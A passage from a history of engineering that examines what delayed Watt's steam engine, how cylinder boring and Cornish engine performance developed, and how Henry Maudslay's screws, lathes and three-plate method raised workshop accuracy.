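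Smeaton clearly thought the engine was too complicated. Smiles is the only source for the claim that he also said nobody could make it accurately. Boulton certainly thought the objection needed an answer, because he told Smeaton in a letter that the firm was training workmen and building tools to make the parts "with more accuracy" and more cheaply. The history book on the website Scriptorium prints the letter.

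### Money and partners

Watt had very little money of his own. He had sold instruments in Glasgow in partnership with John Craig, a merchant who put up most of the funds. The firm's accounts, which appear in the Victorian biography *The Life of James Watt* (Internet Archive), show annual sales of about £600 and a salary of £35 for Watt. Craig died in about 1765, the year Watt invented the separate condenser, and the business declined.

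By 1767 Watt had run up debts of about £1,000 on the engine, more than 28 years of his old salary. Roebuck agreed to pay the debts and the cost of the patent, and to fund further experiments, in return for two-thirds of the invention. But Roebuck had put his own fortune and much of his relatives' money into the flooded mines. When the patent fees came due he could not pay them, and Watt had to borrow from Black.

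Watt surveyed canals because he had a family to support. He earned about £200 in a year of surveying, nearly six times his old salary, while an engine that did not work earned him nothing. He told a friend that he never worked on his own "whims" when he could do anything else. If the engine had paid him even a modest wage between 1770 and 1774, he could have spent far more time on it.

The Atlas Society's *The Industrial Revolution's Indispensable Entrepreneur* goes further and argues that investors like Boulton mattered far more than inventors like Watt or engineers like Wilkinson. The Kinneil engine is evidence against that. Roebuck was an enthusiastic investor who had founded the Carron ironworks, which made the cylinder, but the engine still leaked. In 1769 money could pay for a workshop, a patent and Watt's time, but it does not seem to have been enough to get a good cylinder.

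Boulton, however, also had skilled workmen. Watt first visited Soho in 1767 and met Boulton there the following year, according to a memoir quoted in *Industrial Revolution*. In 1769 Watt and Roebuck offered Boulton a part in the business that covered only three counties. He turned it down because he wanted "to make engines for all the world". He planned to build a factory beside his own, train good workmen and give them better tools than anyone would buy for a single engine. He expected to make engines 20 per cent more cheaply, and he compared the gain in accuracy to the difference between a blacksmith and a maker of mathematical instruments.

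Boulton had identified the problem of accuracy six years before Wilkinson's cylinder mill. But Roebuck refused to accept him as an equal partner, so Watt did not get Boulton's workmen until 1774. This disagreement delayed the work by about five years. It may also have delayed a good cylinder, because Boulton's circle already knew Wilkinson. Before Roebuck's business collapsed, Wilkinson had promised to send a boiler to Soho for another engine designed by Watt.

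The price of the patent suggests that outsiders badly misjudged the invention. Roebuck's creditors gave up two-thirds of the patent for a debt. The owners of Wheal Busy later agreed to pay Boulton and Watt £700 a year for the use of one engine, which saved them an estimated £2,400 a year in coal. The debt was worth less than two years of that fee.

Lack of demand cannot explain the delay. While Watt was still in Scotland, his friend William Small, a doctor in Birmingham, wrote that four or five copper mines in Cornwall were about to close because coal was so expensive. The York Buildings Company was putting off rebuilding its engine while it waited for Watt's, and a mining company in Derbyshire said it would have to abandon its mine unless he could help.

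### The patent and the condenser

The original patent lasted fourteen years from 1769, and nearly six had passed by the end of 1774 without earning Watt or Boulton anything. Boulton hesitated to pay for buildings and machinery because the patent might expire before the engines had covered their cost, so he and Watt had good reason to wait for Parliament to extend it. But this wait can account for at most about seven months, from November 1774, when the engine started running well, to June 1775, when they signed their partnership. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because Wilkinson was also working on the first cylinder that year.

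The condenser is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay. At Kinneil, Watt used a pipe condenser, which cooled the steam inside narrow pipes, and it worked poorly. He had already tried pipes, flat plates and drums, and kept thinking of new pumps and valves. In October 1768 Roebuck had told him he was letting the most active part of his life slip away, and urged him to build an engine of a proper size without stopping even to improve it. This fits Scherer's view of Watt as a perfectionist.

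A leaking cylinder could also make a good condenser seem faulty, because steam that escaped past the piston gave the condenser more to cool. Watt's engine at Kinneil had both a leaking cylinder and a doubtful condenser, so he could not easily tell how much of the trouble each caused.

### A new cylinder in the old engine

The ideal test of boring would be to put a more accurately bored cylinder in an otherwise unchanged engine, and the Kinneil engine comes closest to this. It failed in Scotland, ran well in Birmingham in 1774 and belonged to Boulton and Watt when Wilkinson's first cylinder arrived in 1775. Nobody seems to have published measurements of its coal use with both the old and new cylinders.

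Even without those figures, the order of events suggests that an engine with a separate condenser could beat Newcomen's without a Wilkinson cylinder, at least at this small size. Wilkinson had not yet bored a cylinder for Watt when Watt told his father that this was the best engine yet made. Watt gave his father no figures, but he tended to expect the worst of his own work, so he was probably not boasting. Smiles credited the improvement to the greater skill of Boulton's workmen. They may have fitted the piston better or made the joints tighter, and Watt may also have changed the design since 1770.

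When Boulton and Watt installed their engine at Chacewater in Cornwall in 1778, they used a two-year-old cylinder of Smeaton's as the steam jacket around their own cylinder. A jacket does not need an accurate bore, and they may have thought the old cylinder too inaccurate for a piston. But Watt's engine also got more force from each square inch of piston, so they may simply have wanted a smaller cylinder.

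### How much of the delay the bore explains

Bad cylinders delayed Watt at Kinneil in 1769 and 1770, and again in Birmingham until Wilkinson delivered a good one in 1775. These delays account for perhaps two of the eleven years. The Carron cylinder of 1765 was also bad, but before the patent Watt was still working out the design and had little money to build anything large.

The main dispute is whether poor cylinders explain the delay from 1770 to 1774. Watt spent those years earning a living, and he was free to join Boulton only after Roebuck failed. A tight cylinder might have given Roebuck a working engine in 1769, which would have given others a reason to lend him money. But the condenser was not working properly either, and an 18-inch engine would have been small for mines that a Newcomen engine had failed to drain.

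Lack of money and the wrong partner probably delayed Watt longer than the difficulty of boring cylinders did. If Roebuck had accepted Boulton as an equal partner in 1769, Watt could plausibly have had a good small engine by 1770 or 1771, since Boulton's workmen needed only about six months to get the Kinneil engine running well in 1774. He would still have needed someone to bore large cylinders. Wilkinson might have invented his mill earlier if Boulton had asked him for one, or Watt might have had to wait until 1775 anyway.

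Accurate boring made it possible to build large engines for paying customers. In little more than a year, Boulton and Watt went from an 18-inch trial engine at Soho to a 50-inch engine at Bloomfield, which had nearly eight times the piston area and used a cylinder from Wilkinson.

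## Boulton and Watt's own boring mill and the engines that followed

John Wilkinson cast and bored the cylinders of James Watt's engines from 1776 until 1795, according to the Science Museum Group's *Drawing of Peter Ewart's design for a cylinder boring mill*. Watt and Boulton then built their own boring mill. They copied Wilkinson's principle of a stiff bar held at both ends, but took almost three years to get a large mill into regular use.

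The engines of the next forty years also help show how much accurate boring mattered. The best pumping engine of 1835 raised about ten times as much water per bushel of coal as the best of 1772. More than half of that improvement came after 1811, by which time mine owners had been able to buy accurately bored cylinders for 35 years.

### Why the firm stopped buying cylinders

For its first twenty years the firm supplied drawings, supervised the building and made only a few parts of each engine, such as valves. The customer bought the rest and paid the firm one-third of what the engine saved on coal each year compared with a Newcomen engine (Nuvolari 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). These terms depended on Watt's patent, which would expire in 1800. After that the partners would have to earn their money by making engines, and according to Grace's Guide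 they opened Soho Foundry, near Birmingham, in 1796 for this purpose.

Wilkinson had also become a risky supplier. By the usual account, he quarrelled with his brother William, who had a share in the Bersham works, and William told Boulton and Watt that John had been selling engines of their design without paying them.

The firm had sometimes been short of capacity too. In May 1778 it was refusing to begin any new engine before 1779, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project, an online history. The engines worked well, but the firm could not supply enough of them. Few people yet knew how to assemble one of Watt's engines, so cylinders may not have been the cause of the shortage.

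### The mill at Soho Foundry

In 1795 Peter Ewart, an engineer working for the firm, designed a mill to bore cylinders upright. Watt's son James sent the plan to Boulton that June, calling him "the advocate of that mode of operating". The cylinder hung by its top flange from timbers above a masonry pit, and eight struts with adjusting screws held it steady. A solid bar 12 inches thick and 14½ feet long stood inside the cylinder. A gear wheel at the foot turned the bar, while two toothed racks pulled the cutting head upwards.

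A vertical layout would have avoided the main faults of Wilkinson's mill. An upright cylinder does not flatten into an oval under its own weight, an upright bar does not sag, and the iron chips fall clear of the cutters. Watt rejected it and asked for a horizontal mill. Nobody seems to have recorded his reason, but he had seen a horizontal mill produce good cylinders for twenty years. In 1802 Michael Billingsley patented a vertical mill, built of metal on a masonry base.

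Grace's Guide describes the horizontal mill's early troubles, using George Demidowicz's 2022 history of the Soho works. A 16-horsepower steam engine drove the mill and several other machines through a complicated set of shafts and gears. Ewart's men first tried the mill on 1 December 1796, and it vibrated.

Gears were a likely cause. Each pair of teeth knocks slightly as it takes up the load, which can shake the bar and make the cutters leave ripples in the iron. A large cylinder makes this worse. The cutters in a 64-inch cylinder work 32 inches from the centre of the bar, so the same cutting force puts more than twice as much torque on the bar as in a 28-inch cylinder.

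The engineers replaced one pair of gears with a worm drive, in which a screw turns a toothed wheel. The screw's thread slides along the teeth instead of knocking against them. William Murdoch, the firm's most experienced engineer, favoured this system. The worm drive helped, but the problems continued, so they replaced some of the other gears with belts, which stretch slightly and absorb jolts.

At the end of 1798 Murdoch altered the mill again and ordered a larger boring bar from the Low Moor Company, which delivered it in mid-1799. A bar's stiffness in bending and twisting rises with the fourth power of its thickness, so a bar a quarter thicker is about 2.4 times as stiff. Boulton and Watt also gave the mill its own 3-horsepower engine. The mill started work that October, and its first job, a 64-inch cylinder, took 27½ days.

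Boulton and Watt had money, good engineers, a plan of the Bersham mill and twenty years of experience with its cylinders, but they still had to find out how to drive the boring bar smoothly and how thick to make it. Some of the delay came from equipping a whole factory and waiting about six months for the new bar. But the mill shook on its first trial, and they made most of their changes to stop the shaking.

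If the Soho mill cut like the Bersham one, with three passes and a sixteenth of an inch of advance per turn, a cylinder 9 feet long would have needed about 5,200 turns, and each cutter would have travelled about 16 miles through the iron. To finish in 27½ days of twelve hours each, the bar would have made roughly one turn every four minutes. At that rate the mill could bore about eleven such cylinders in a year of 300 working days.

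That pace limited output, which the firm could raise by spending money. It had already installed a smaller mill, and in 1801 it increased the power of the engine driving the large one to 4 horsepower. A second mill of the same design would have doubled the output but shaken just as much. The pace and the shaking were connected, however, because an operator can often reduce shaking by running a machine more slowly, so some of those 27½ days may have come from slowing the mill to get a smooth bore.

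The firm probably lost few sales because of the slow pace. Nuvolari counts 49 pumping engines the firm put up in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, about two a year, and most were much smaller than 64 inches.

### Duty from 1769 to 1835

Watt introduced duty, the number of pounds of water raised one foot per bushel of coal, and later writers calculated it for older engines from the engines' records. Nuvolari gives the bushel as 84 pounds, but other writers on Cornwall use 94. The difference could change a figure by about 12 per cent, which is small compared with the gains in the table.

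A bushel of good coal releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat, so at a duty of 5.6 million the engine turned about 0.6 per cent of that heat into useful work.

The figures up to 1798 come from William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), and the later ones from monthly reports that Joel Lean, a Cornish mine manager, began in 1811. Nobody measured the duty of the first Newcomen engines, but Pole thought the design hardly improved between about 1720 and John Smeaton's work half a century later, so the duty of the 1769 engines is a fair guide to theirs.

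| Date | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines near Newcastle | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 1772 | Smeaton's engine at Longbenton | – | 9.5 |
| 1778 | 2 Newcomen engines at Poldice, Cornwall | 7.0 | – |
| About 1778 | 2 Watt engines, tested by Smeaton | 18 | 18.5 |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 | – |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines in Cornwall | 15.8 | 27.5 |
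| 1813 | 29 engines in Lean's reports | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1821 | 45 engines in Lean's reports | 28.2 | 42.8 |
| 1828 | 57 engines in Lean's reports | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1835 | 51 engines in Lean's reports | 47.8 | 91.7 |

Pole credits Smeaton's gain of nearly 50 per cent entirely to better proportions, without any new invention, although Smeaton also had the Carron boring mill. Watt's engines doubled the duty of Smeaton's. Pole reports that Smeaton confirmed this on engines at Birmingham and Hull.

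Accurate boring has its strongest claim to credit for this doubling, because Watt's engine needed a better cylinder than Newcomen's. But the fuel saving came mainly from the separate condenser. Smeaton asked Boulton and Watt for permission to add one to his own engines without completely rebuilding them. Where coal was cheap, other engineers later used condensers on engines with open-topped cylinders, so the condenser was useful even without Watt's closed cylinder.

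### The flat years

Mine owners in Cornwall replaced all their Newcomen engines with Watt's in about twelve years, according to Pole. Most of the new cylinders probably came from Wilkinson. Average duty rose only from about 18 million in 1778 to 20.5 million in 1815. If accuracy had still been the main limit, duty should have risen more as the makers gained experience.

A list that a committee drew up in 1798, during a dispute over the engines' performance, also points to other causes. In Pole's version, three engines with 20-inch cylinders had duties of 10.0, 12.4 and 15.0 million, and two with 36-inch cylinders had duties of 18.5 and 24.5 million. Within each group, the engines shared a general design and cylinder size, so much of the difference must come from the boilers, the pumps, the depth of the mine or the enginemen's care. Worn piston packing could also explain some of it.

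The best engine on the list, at Herland, reached about 27 million. Watt examined it, called it perfect and reportedly said nobody could improve on it.

Watt's patent may have held back improvement. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, one after the other, but Boulton and Watt used the patent to obstruct him. Nuvolari concludes that the patent badly slowed the development of steam engines. However, it cannot explain the slow progress after it expired in 1800, when mine owners enjoyed the end of the payments and neglected their engines until 1811.

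### High-pressure steam

The largest gains after 1811 came from expansion, which Watt had patented in 1782. The engineman closes the steam valve partway through the piston's stroke. The steam already in the cylinder keeps pushing the piston as it expands, so the engine gets more work from each pound of steam.

A simplified formula gives the work from a fixed volume of steam:

W = p(1 + ln r) − br

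Here p is the steam pressure, r is the factor by which the steam expands, and b is the pressure lost to friction and an imperfect vacuum. Newcomen expected to lose about 5 pounds per square inch, a reasonable value for b. Pressures are measured from a perfect vacuum, so atmospheric pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch.

At 15 pounds per square inch, roughly the pressure Watt used, a pound of steam does about 38,000 foot-pounds of work without expansion. Closing the steam valve halfway through the stroke raises this to about 58,000, but it also reduces the average net push on the piston by nearly a quarter, so the engine needs a larger cylinder for the same work per stroke.

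At 50 pounds per square inch, a typical pressure for the later Cornish engines, a pound of steam that expands to eight times its volume does about 140,000 foot-pounds of work. The average push on the piston is also greater than in Watt's engine without expansion. Making that pound of steam takes only about 2 per cent more heat than at 15 pounds per square inch. Real engines gained less because some steam leaked or condensed on the cylinder wall.

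Watt expected expansion to raise the duty of his engines from about 20 to 26 million, but the Lean family found no record that engines achieved this. Pole blamed the low pressure of the steam.

Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, was willing to use much higher pressures. In 1805 he had a small engine working in the Weith mine, with its cylinder inside the boiler and steam at 30 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, by his son Francis, includes a recollection that these engines were cheap and easy to make. At that pressure a 12-inch piston pushes as hard, before friction, as the 21-inch piston of Newcomen's engine at Dudley Castle. High pressure therefore let builders avoid the large cylinders that were hard to bore.

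Mine owners were still afraid to use high-pressure steam in their big pumping engines, in case it broke the pump rods and valves. Trevithick built the first high-pressure pumping engine of the Cornish type at Wheal Prosper in 1811–12. It used steam at about 100 pounds per square inch and let it expand. Instead of a piston, it had a thick pole that slid through packing at the mouth of a closed case. The pole did not touch the case, so the case needed no accurate bore. Grace's Guide notes that this made the engine easier to build for mechanics without slide lathes or planing machines.

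Between 1816 and 1821 Cornish engineers generally adopted Trevithick's high-pressure engine with an ordinary Watt-type cylinder and piston rather than his pole engine.

### Boilers, insulation and fitting

High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers. Watt had replaced Newcomen's domed boiler with one shaped like a covered wagon, which gave the fire more surface to heat, but pressure would bulge its flat sides. Trevithick used a cylinder, whose wall carries the load as an even tension. When the steam is 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, the wall of a cylindrical boiler 6 feet across, made of half-inch plate, is under a tension of about 2,900 pounds per square inch. Wrought iron can bear many times that, although riveted joints are weaker than the plate.

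Keeping the cylinder hot also saved steam. Steam cools as it expands and chills the cylinder wall, so the next charge condenses on the cold metal. Watt's steam jacket had reduced this loss. In the mid-1820s Samuel Grose, another Cornish engineer, began insulating engines, and in 1827 he applied this and other changes to the engine at Wheal Towan. The best duty in Lean's reports rose from 45.2 million in 1826 to 76.8 million in 1828. No comparable advance in boring is known from those two years.

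A trial at the Binner Downs mine came closer to changing one thing at a time. Richard Trevithick reported in a letter of December 1828, also printed by his son Francis, that heating the engine through flues raised its duty with no other change.

The effect of better fitting is harder to measure. Pole praised the workmanship at Soho and said the partners watched over parts made elsewhere, because a badly made engine would waste fuel and cost them money. Later he also praised the quality of the engines Arthur Woolf built in Cornwall, and he thought better pumps and working parts had reduced friction. He gave no figures for any of this.

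High pressure made a good fit more important. In the simplified figures above, a leak of a given width around the piston wastes about four times as large a share of the steam in the high-pressure engine as in Watt's engine without expansion. The steam pushes through the gap harder, and the engine uses much less steam for the same work. A duty of 90 million therefore required good cylinders, but makers could already bore them, and Watt's engines with such cylinders seldom passed 27 million.

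Boulton and Watt's old 60-inch engine at the Stray Park mine doubled its duty without any reported change of cylinder, from 16 million when Lean first measured it in 1811 to 32 million within three years. The improvement came from better care. The engine may have been in poor repair at the start, and the enginemen may have repacked the piston more carefully.

### Sharing results in Cornwall

Lean's reports listed each engine's size, load, coal consumption and duty, so any engineer could see which design performed best. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari argues that this openness sped up improvement. Nobody had a theory explaining why high-pressure steam saved so much coal, so engineers learned by comparing engines. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and good results in the reports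 won them the next job.

They also mostly stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were the most economical in the country. When Woolf offered his patented two-cylinder engine in return for a share of the fuel savings, most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the easily opened steam valve he invented in 1823.

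The timing does not fully support Nuvolari's argument. Average duty rose only from 19.3 million in 1812, when the reports were new, to 20.5 million in 1815. It climbed quickly once high-pressure engines spread, reaching 26.5 million in 1817. The reports probably did more to spread and refine Trevithick's design than to improve the older engines, although Stray Park is a striking exception. The averages also cover a changing group of engines, which grew from 21 in 1812 to 61 in 1838.

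Few people outside Cornwall followed its example. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) finds that Lancashire kept using Watt's low-pressure engine even though engineers there widely discussed the Cornish results. Cornish mines had to bring their coal by sea from Wales, while Lancashire's mill owners had coal nearby and less to gain from saving fuel.

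Some engineers did not believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that such figures broke the laws of nature. He calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The 61 engines in Lean's reports that year averaged 48.7 million.

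## Maudslay's lathes, screws and flat plates

John Wilkinson's mill bored straight cylinders because a true bar guided the cutters, but a workman first had to make the bar true. Any machine that guides a tool copies the faults of its guide into the work. If that work becomes the guide in another machine, the second machine copies those faults and adds new ones. Even so, between about 1797 and his death in 1831, the London machine maker Henry Maudslay repeatedly made things more accurate than his workshop's own tools.

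Maudslay was a soldier's son who started work at twelve in Woolwich Arsenal, the government's gun works near London. At eighteen he joined the lockmaker Joseph Bramah. According to Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916), a reprinted chapter by the historian Joseph Roe, he was general foreman within about a year. He left in 1797 to set up his own shop, because Bramah would not pay him more than 30 shillings a week.

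Bramah's lock may also have had to wait for better workshops. He patented it in 1784, but the skilled hand work it needed cost too much. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) follows the historian L. T. C. Rolt, who argued that commercial production began only when Maudslay arrived six years later and built special machines for the parts. It also notes the objection that Bramah published a book about locks in 1788, which he would hardly have done if he could not make his own. On either view, a good locksmith could make the parts, and the obstacle was the cost of the labour.

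### The lathes of about 1797 and 1800

A lathe spins a piece of metal or wood while a tool cuts it. Most lathes of the 1790s had wooden frames, and the turner pressed the tool against the work by hand. A slide rest is a carriage that holds the tool and moves it along straight guides, so the turner only has to wind a handle. A bar turned this way comes out about as straight as the guides.

To cut an even screw thread, the tool also has to travel at a steady rate as the work turns. A long screw, called the lead screw, drives the carriage along the bed in step with the work.

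Maudslay's earliest surviving screw-cutting lathe has a slide rest and a lead screw on a metal bed about three feet long. Cantrell and Cookson date it to around 1797, and the Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800* dates it to a few years later. The bed is two parallel triangular bars with the lead screw between them. The slide rest rides on both bars and has a dial that shows the depth of the cut. According to Roe, the lead screw has four threads to the inch. At first, Maudslay replaced the lead screw to cut a different thread. Later he added change wheels, gears that the workman swaps to change how fast the lead screw turns.

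Grace's Guide's *Early Lathes* explains that makers chose triangular bars because a workman had to make only the two upper faces true, since the underside guided nothing. This saved a good deal of filing before workshops had planing machines, which cut long flat surfaces by power. A single bar bent and twisted too easily. Two bars were much stiffer, but the maker had to get them parallel.

Maudslay's other early lathe is a small one with a brass plate reading "H. Maudslay 1800". It has a cast-iron bed instead of bars, and its lead screw, with 30 threads to the inch, stays permanently in place. An adjustable stay stops a thin rod from springing away from the tool. The Science Museum Group's *Model of screw-cutting lathe with associated tools* treats it as a model of a machine for cutting large screws, in which a labourer turned the work with a capstan wheel while a machinist looked after the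 tool. Roe lists 28 change wheels, with 15 to 50 teeth, while Grace's Guide's *Henry Maudslay* gives the number as 26.

### How change wheels set the thread

Suppose the lead screw has 10 threads to the inch, and the gears turn it twice while the work turns five times. Two turns of the lead screw move the tool two tenths of an inch. Over that distance the work makes five turns, so the tool cuts five threads. Five threads in two tenths of an inch makes 25 threads to the inch. In general,

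threads per inch on the work = threads per inch on the lead screw × (turns of the work ÷ turns of the lead screw).

A wheel of 20 teeth on the work's spindle and one of 50 teeth on the lead screw would do this, because five turns of the small wheel and two turns of the large one each pass 100 teeth. A third wheel between them fills the gap and reverses the direction of the lead screw without changing the ratio.

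The lathe of 1800 carried a rack of sample screws with 16 to 100 threads to the inch. The finest sample had the finest thread that one pair of the lathe's wheels could cut, since 30 × 50 ÷ 15 = 100.

The gears do little harm to the accuracy of the thread. The gear ratio depends only on the number of teeth, so the lead screw still makes exactly two turns for every five of the work even if the teeth are badly spaced. Uneven teeth push the carriage slightly ahead and then let it fall behind, but this error repeats with each turn of the wheel and does not build up along the screw.

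A lathe reproduces faults in its lead screw in the work. If the lead screw is slightly coarse, so that 100 turns move the carriage 10.01 inches instead of 10, every screw the lathe cuts will be too long by one part in a thousand. Local faults are copied too. Where a thread of the lead screw is a thousandth of an inch out of place, the tool will be out by the same amount, whatever gears the workman has fitted. That error is 1 per cent of the spacing on a lead screw with threads a tenth of an inch apart, but 2.5 per cent on the 25-thread screw. The bed also flexes and the tool wears, so a screw cut on a lathe tends to be a little worse than the lead screw used to cut it.

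### Making a screw without a screw

Somebody also had to make the first lead screw without one to copy. The London lathe maker Charles Holtzapffel collected the methods in the 1840s. His *On Originating Screws* describes how Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, made a screw seven feet long and six inches thick. Robinson wrapped paper round a cylinder, marked slanting lines on it and pricked them through into the metal. He then cut a rough thread with chisel and file. To finish the thread, he cast a nut of lead and tin round the screw, fixed cutters to the nut and turned the screw through it. The nut gripped many hand-cut threads at once, so the cutters followed something like their average.

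Maudslay tried most of the known methods of cutting screws, including steel bands and sloping guides, and preferred an inclined knife. Roe describes this as a crescent-shaped blade of hardened steel that nearly fitted round a cylinder of soft material such as wood, tin or brass. Maudslay set the blade's angle with a large graduated wheel and pressed its edge into the turning cylinder. Because the edge lay slightly askew, it cut a spiral groove, and the cylinder and blade moved past each other like a screw through a nut. A pointed tool on a small slide then deepened the groove into a thread.

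The spacing of the threads depends on the thickness of the cylinder and the slant of the knife:

spacing = π × diameter × tan(angle).

For a cylinder one inch in diameter and 10 threads to the inch, the knife needs a slant of about 1.8 degrees. An error of only one sixtieth of a degree in that slant changes the thread spacing by nearly 1 per cent, which adds up to about a tenth of an inch over a foot of screw.

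The knife could therefore not be relied on to cut a screw of exactly the right length, but it worked well for cutting an even one. Its angle stayed the same along the cylinder, so the threads were evenly spaced as long as the cylinder was uniformly thick and the edge did not slip. Maudslay made some hundreds of screws this way, and Holtzapffel says that many of them agreed remarkably well with one another. Maudslay then picked the best as the lead screw for a lathe. A screw that is too long by the same proportion everywhere is much easier to correct than one with scattered faults.

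### Correcting a screw

Holtzapffel's *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation* lists how Maudslay improved his lead screws. He turned the screw end for end, or used a different stretch of it, so that its faults fell in different places on the copies. He also linked two lead screws with a bar and drove the tool from the middle of the bar. Where one screw ran four thousandths of an inch ahead and the other two thousandths behind, the tool was only one thousandth ahead. He made steel screws into taps, which cut threads inside holes. He used the taps to make dies, which cut threads on rods, and used the dies to even out small errors in other screws.

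With great perseverance he produced a brass screw about seven feet long that differed from a standard measure by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or less than one part in 1,300. To correct even an error of one part in 1,000 with change wheels, he would have needed one wheel of 1,000 teeth and another of 999. With teeth a tenth of an inch apart, each wheel would have been nearly 32 inches across.

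Maudslay used a lever instead. The lead screw carried two slides, one on top of the other, with the tool on the upper one. A bent lever pivoted on the lower slide. Its short arm moved the upper slide, and its long arm, ten times the length, followed a straight bar beside the lathe. When the bar was parallel to the tool's path, the lever stayed still and the lathe copied the lead screw exactly. Setting the bar at a slant made the lever turn slowly as the slides travelled, which gradually pulled the tool back. To take a sixteenth of an inch off a seven-foot screw, he had to set the bar five eighths of an inch out of line from end to end.

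Because the lever divided any error in setting the bar by ten, a workman who could place the bar to a hundredth of an inch could correct the length of a screw to a thousandth. The method required a reliable standard of length, and it spread the correction evenly, so it could not fix a screw that was coarse in one place and fine in another.

In 1810 Maudslay learned how uneven his screws still were. His friend John Barton had been perfecting screws by another method, in which a chain or flexible band unwound from a drum and pulled the tool along. Each man made a screw 15 inches long with the same spacing. The two screws matched along their whole length when placed side by side, and both men thought them perfect. They gave the screws to Edward Troughton, a leading maker of mathematical instruments. He fixed two microscopes a set distance apart and used them to compare the length of 20, 50 or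 100 threads at different places on the same screw. Both screws were full of errors. Some parts were coarser than others, and some threads were "drunk", meaning that their slant varied.

Troughton's test measured one part of a screw against another, so it needed no perfect screw for comparison. Maudslay and Barton could not have corrected faults they could not see, and Holtzapffel writes that both went back to work and eventually succeeded. A workshop can outdo its tools partly because it can often detect errors smaller than those its machines make, which a patient workman can then remove.

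### A nut with 600 threads

Maudslay's most admired screw was five feet long and two inches thick, with 50 threads to the inch. Its foot-long nut had 600 threads. According to Cantrell and Cookson, he intended it for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments at Greenwich, and it won a government award of £1,000. That was nearly thirteen years' pay at the 30 shillings a week he had earned from Bramah.

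A long nut rests on many threads at once, so a single thread that sits too far forward can shift it only slightly, whereas a short nut follows every irregularity in the few threads it touches. If the thread errors were random and all 600 threads shared the load equally, the error in the nut's position would be about one twenty-fourth of a typical thread's error, because the average of random errors shrinks with the square root of their number. The true gain was probably smaller, because the most prominent threads carry most of the load until they wear down.

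The nut averages out only local faults in the screw. If the whole screw is one part in a thousand too coarse, a nut of any length will travel one part in a thousand too far. Still, a nut that long is a demanding test of evenness, because the threads are only 0.02 inches apart. If the spacing in the nut differed from that in the screw by one part in a thousand, the mismatch over a foot would be 0.012 inches, more than half the distance between threads, and the nut would jam.

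Each full turn of the screw moved the nut a fiftieth of an inch, so by turning it only slightly an instrument maker could rule lines visible only through a microscope. Cantrell and Cookson remark that this screw was far more accurate than an industrial workshop needed. Steam engines did not require such accuracy, but astronomers needed it, and the government was willing to pay for it.

### Three plates

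Maudslay's workmen kept surface plates, made as flat as possible, on their benches as the workshop's reference for flatness. They used the plates to check the beds of lathes and printing presses, and steam-engine valves, which slide over a flat metal face and leak if either surface is uneven. To test a part, a fitter can smear a plate thinly with colour, rub the part against it and scrape away the spots that pick up the colour, but this works only if the plate is already flat.

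Two plates rubbed together can touch all over without being flat, because a slight dome on one can fit an equal hollow in the other. A third plate can expose the fault. Suppose plate B has a dome two thousandths of an inch high in the middle, and a workman scrapes plates A and C until each fits B. Both are then hollow by two thousandths, so when he puts A against C, they touch only round the rims, with a gap of four thousandths in the middle.

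He now scrapes the rims of A and C by about equal amounts until the plates fit each other, which leaves both nearly flat. He then uses them to find the dome on B. If he took slightly more off one than the other, a small dome or hollow remains, and another round of comparisons shows it at twice its size.

A little algebra shows why the method ends in a flat surface. Call the height of each plate at a given spot, measured from a perfect plane, a, b and c. Two plates fit only where one is high by as much as the other is low. So if all three fit in every pairing,

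a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c. Putting that into the third gives 2a = 0, so a is zero, and b and c must be zero as well.

This reasoning holds for domes and hollows but can fail for lopsided shapes, because the plates meet face to face, with the left side of one against the right side of the other. A twisted plate has two high corners diagonally opposite each other and two low ones. If all three plates have the same twist, the high corners of each meet the low corners of the others, and every pair fits. To find the twist, the workman gives one plate a quarter turn. High corners then meet high corners, and the plates rock. Turning the plates also exposes a few other lopsided shapes that pass the simple test.

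The process needed no flat object to start from, only a way to see where two surfaces touched. The final accuracy depended on how fine a mark the workman could see and how firmly the plates kept their shape. He still needed skill, because he did the scraping by hand.

It is uncertain who introduced the method. James Nasmyth, who became Maudslay's assistant in 1829, wrote in his 1883 autobiography that Maudslay's shop made its plates three at a time, rubbed each on the others and finished them with steel scrapers. Joseph Whitworth, later famous for his gauges and standard screw thread, had worked there around 1826. In 1840 he presented a very similar method as his own to the British Association, a scientific society, in Glasgow.

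Cantrell and Cookson note that most historians have sided with Nasmyth, but that a biographer of Whitworth questioned Nasmyth's account in 1996. Nasmyth was writing more than forty years after Whitworth's talk, and according to some stories the two men were on bad terms. Cantrell and Cookson think that Maudslay valued true plates, but that his own were imperfect and Whitworth soon made better ones. Whitworth began working on the problem while Maudslay employed him, perhaps because Maudslay asked him to.

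The dates further weaken Nasmyth's evidence. He could describe only what he saw on the benches after 1829, and Whitworth had been in the shop about three years earlier, so Whitworth might have influenced the plates Nasmyth admired. Nasmyth himself called the method a very old mechanical "dodge", which would mean that neither Maudslay nor Whitworth invented it.

### The Lord Chancellor

Maudslay did not trust ordinary calipers because their readings depended on how the workman held them. Around 1805 he made a bench micrometer, which measures a part by closing two jaws on it with a fine screw. He nicknamed it the Lord Chancellor, after England's highest judge, because it settled disputes about size.

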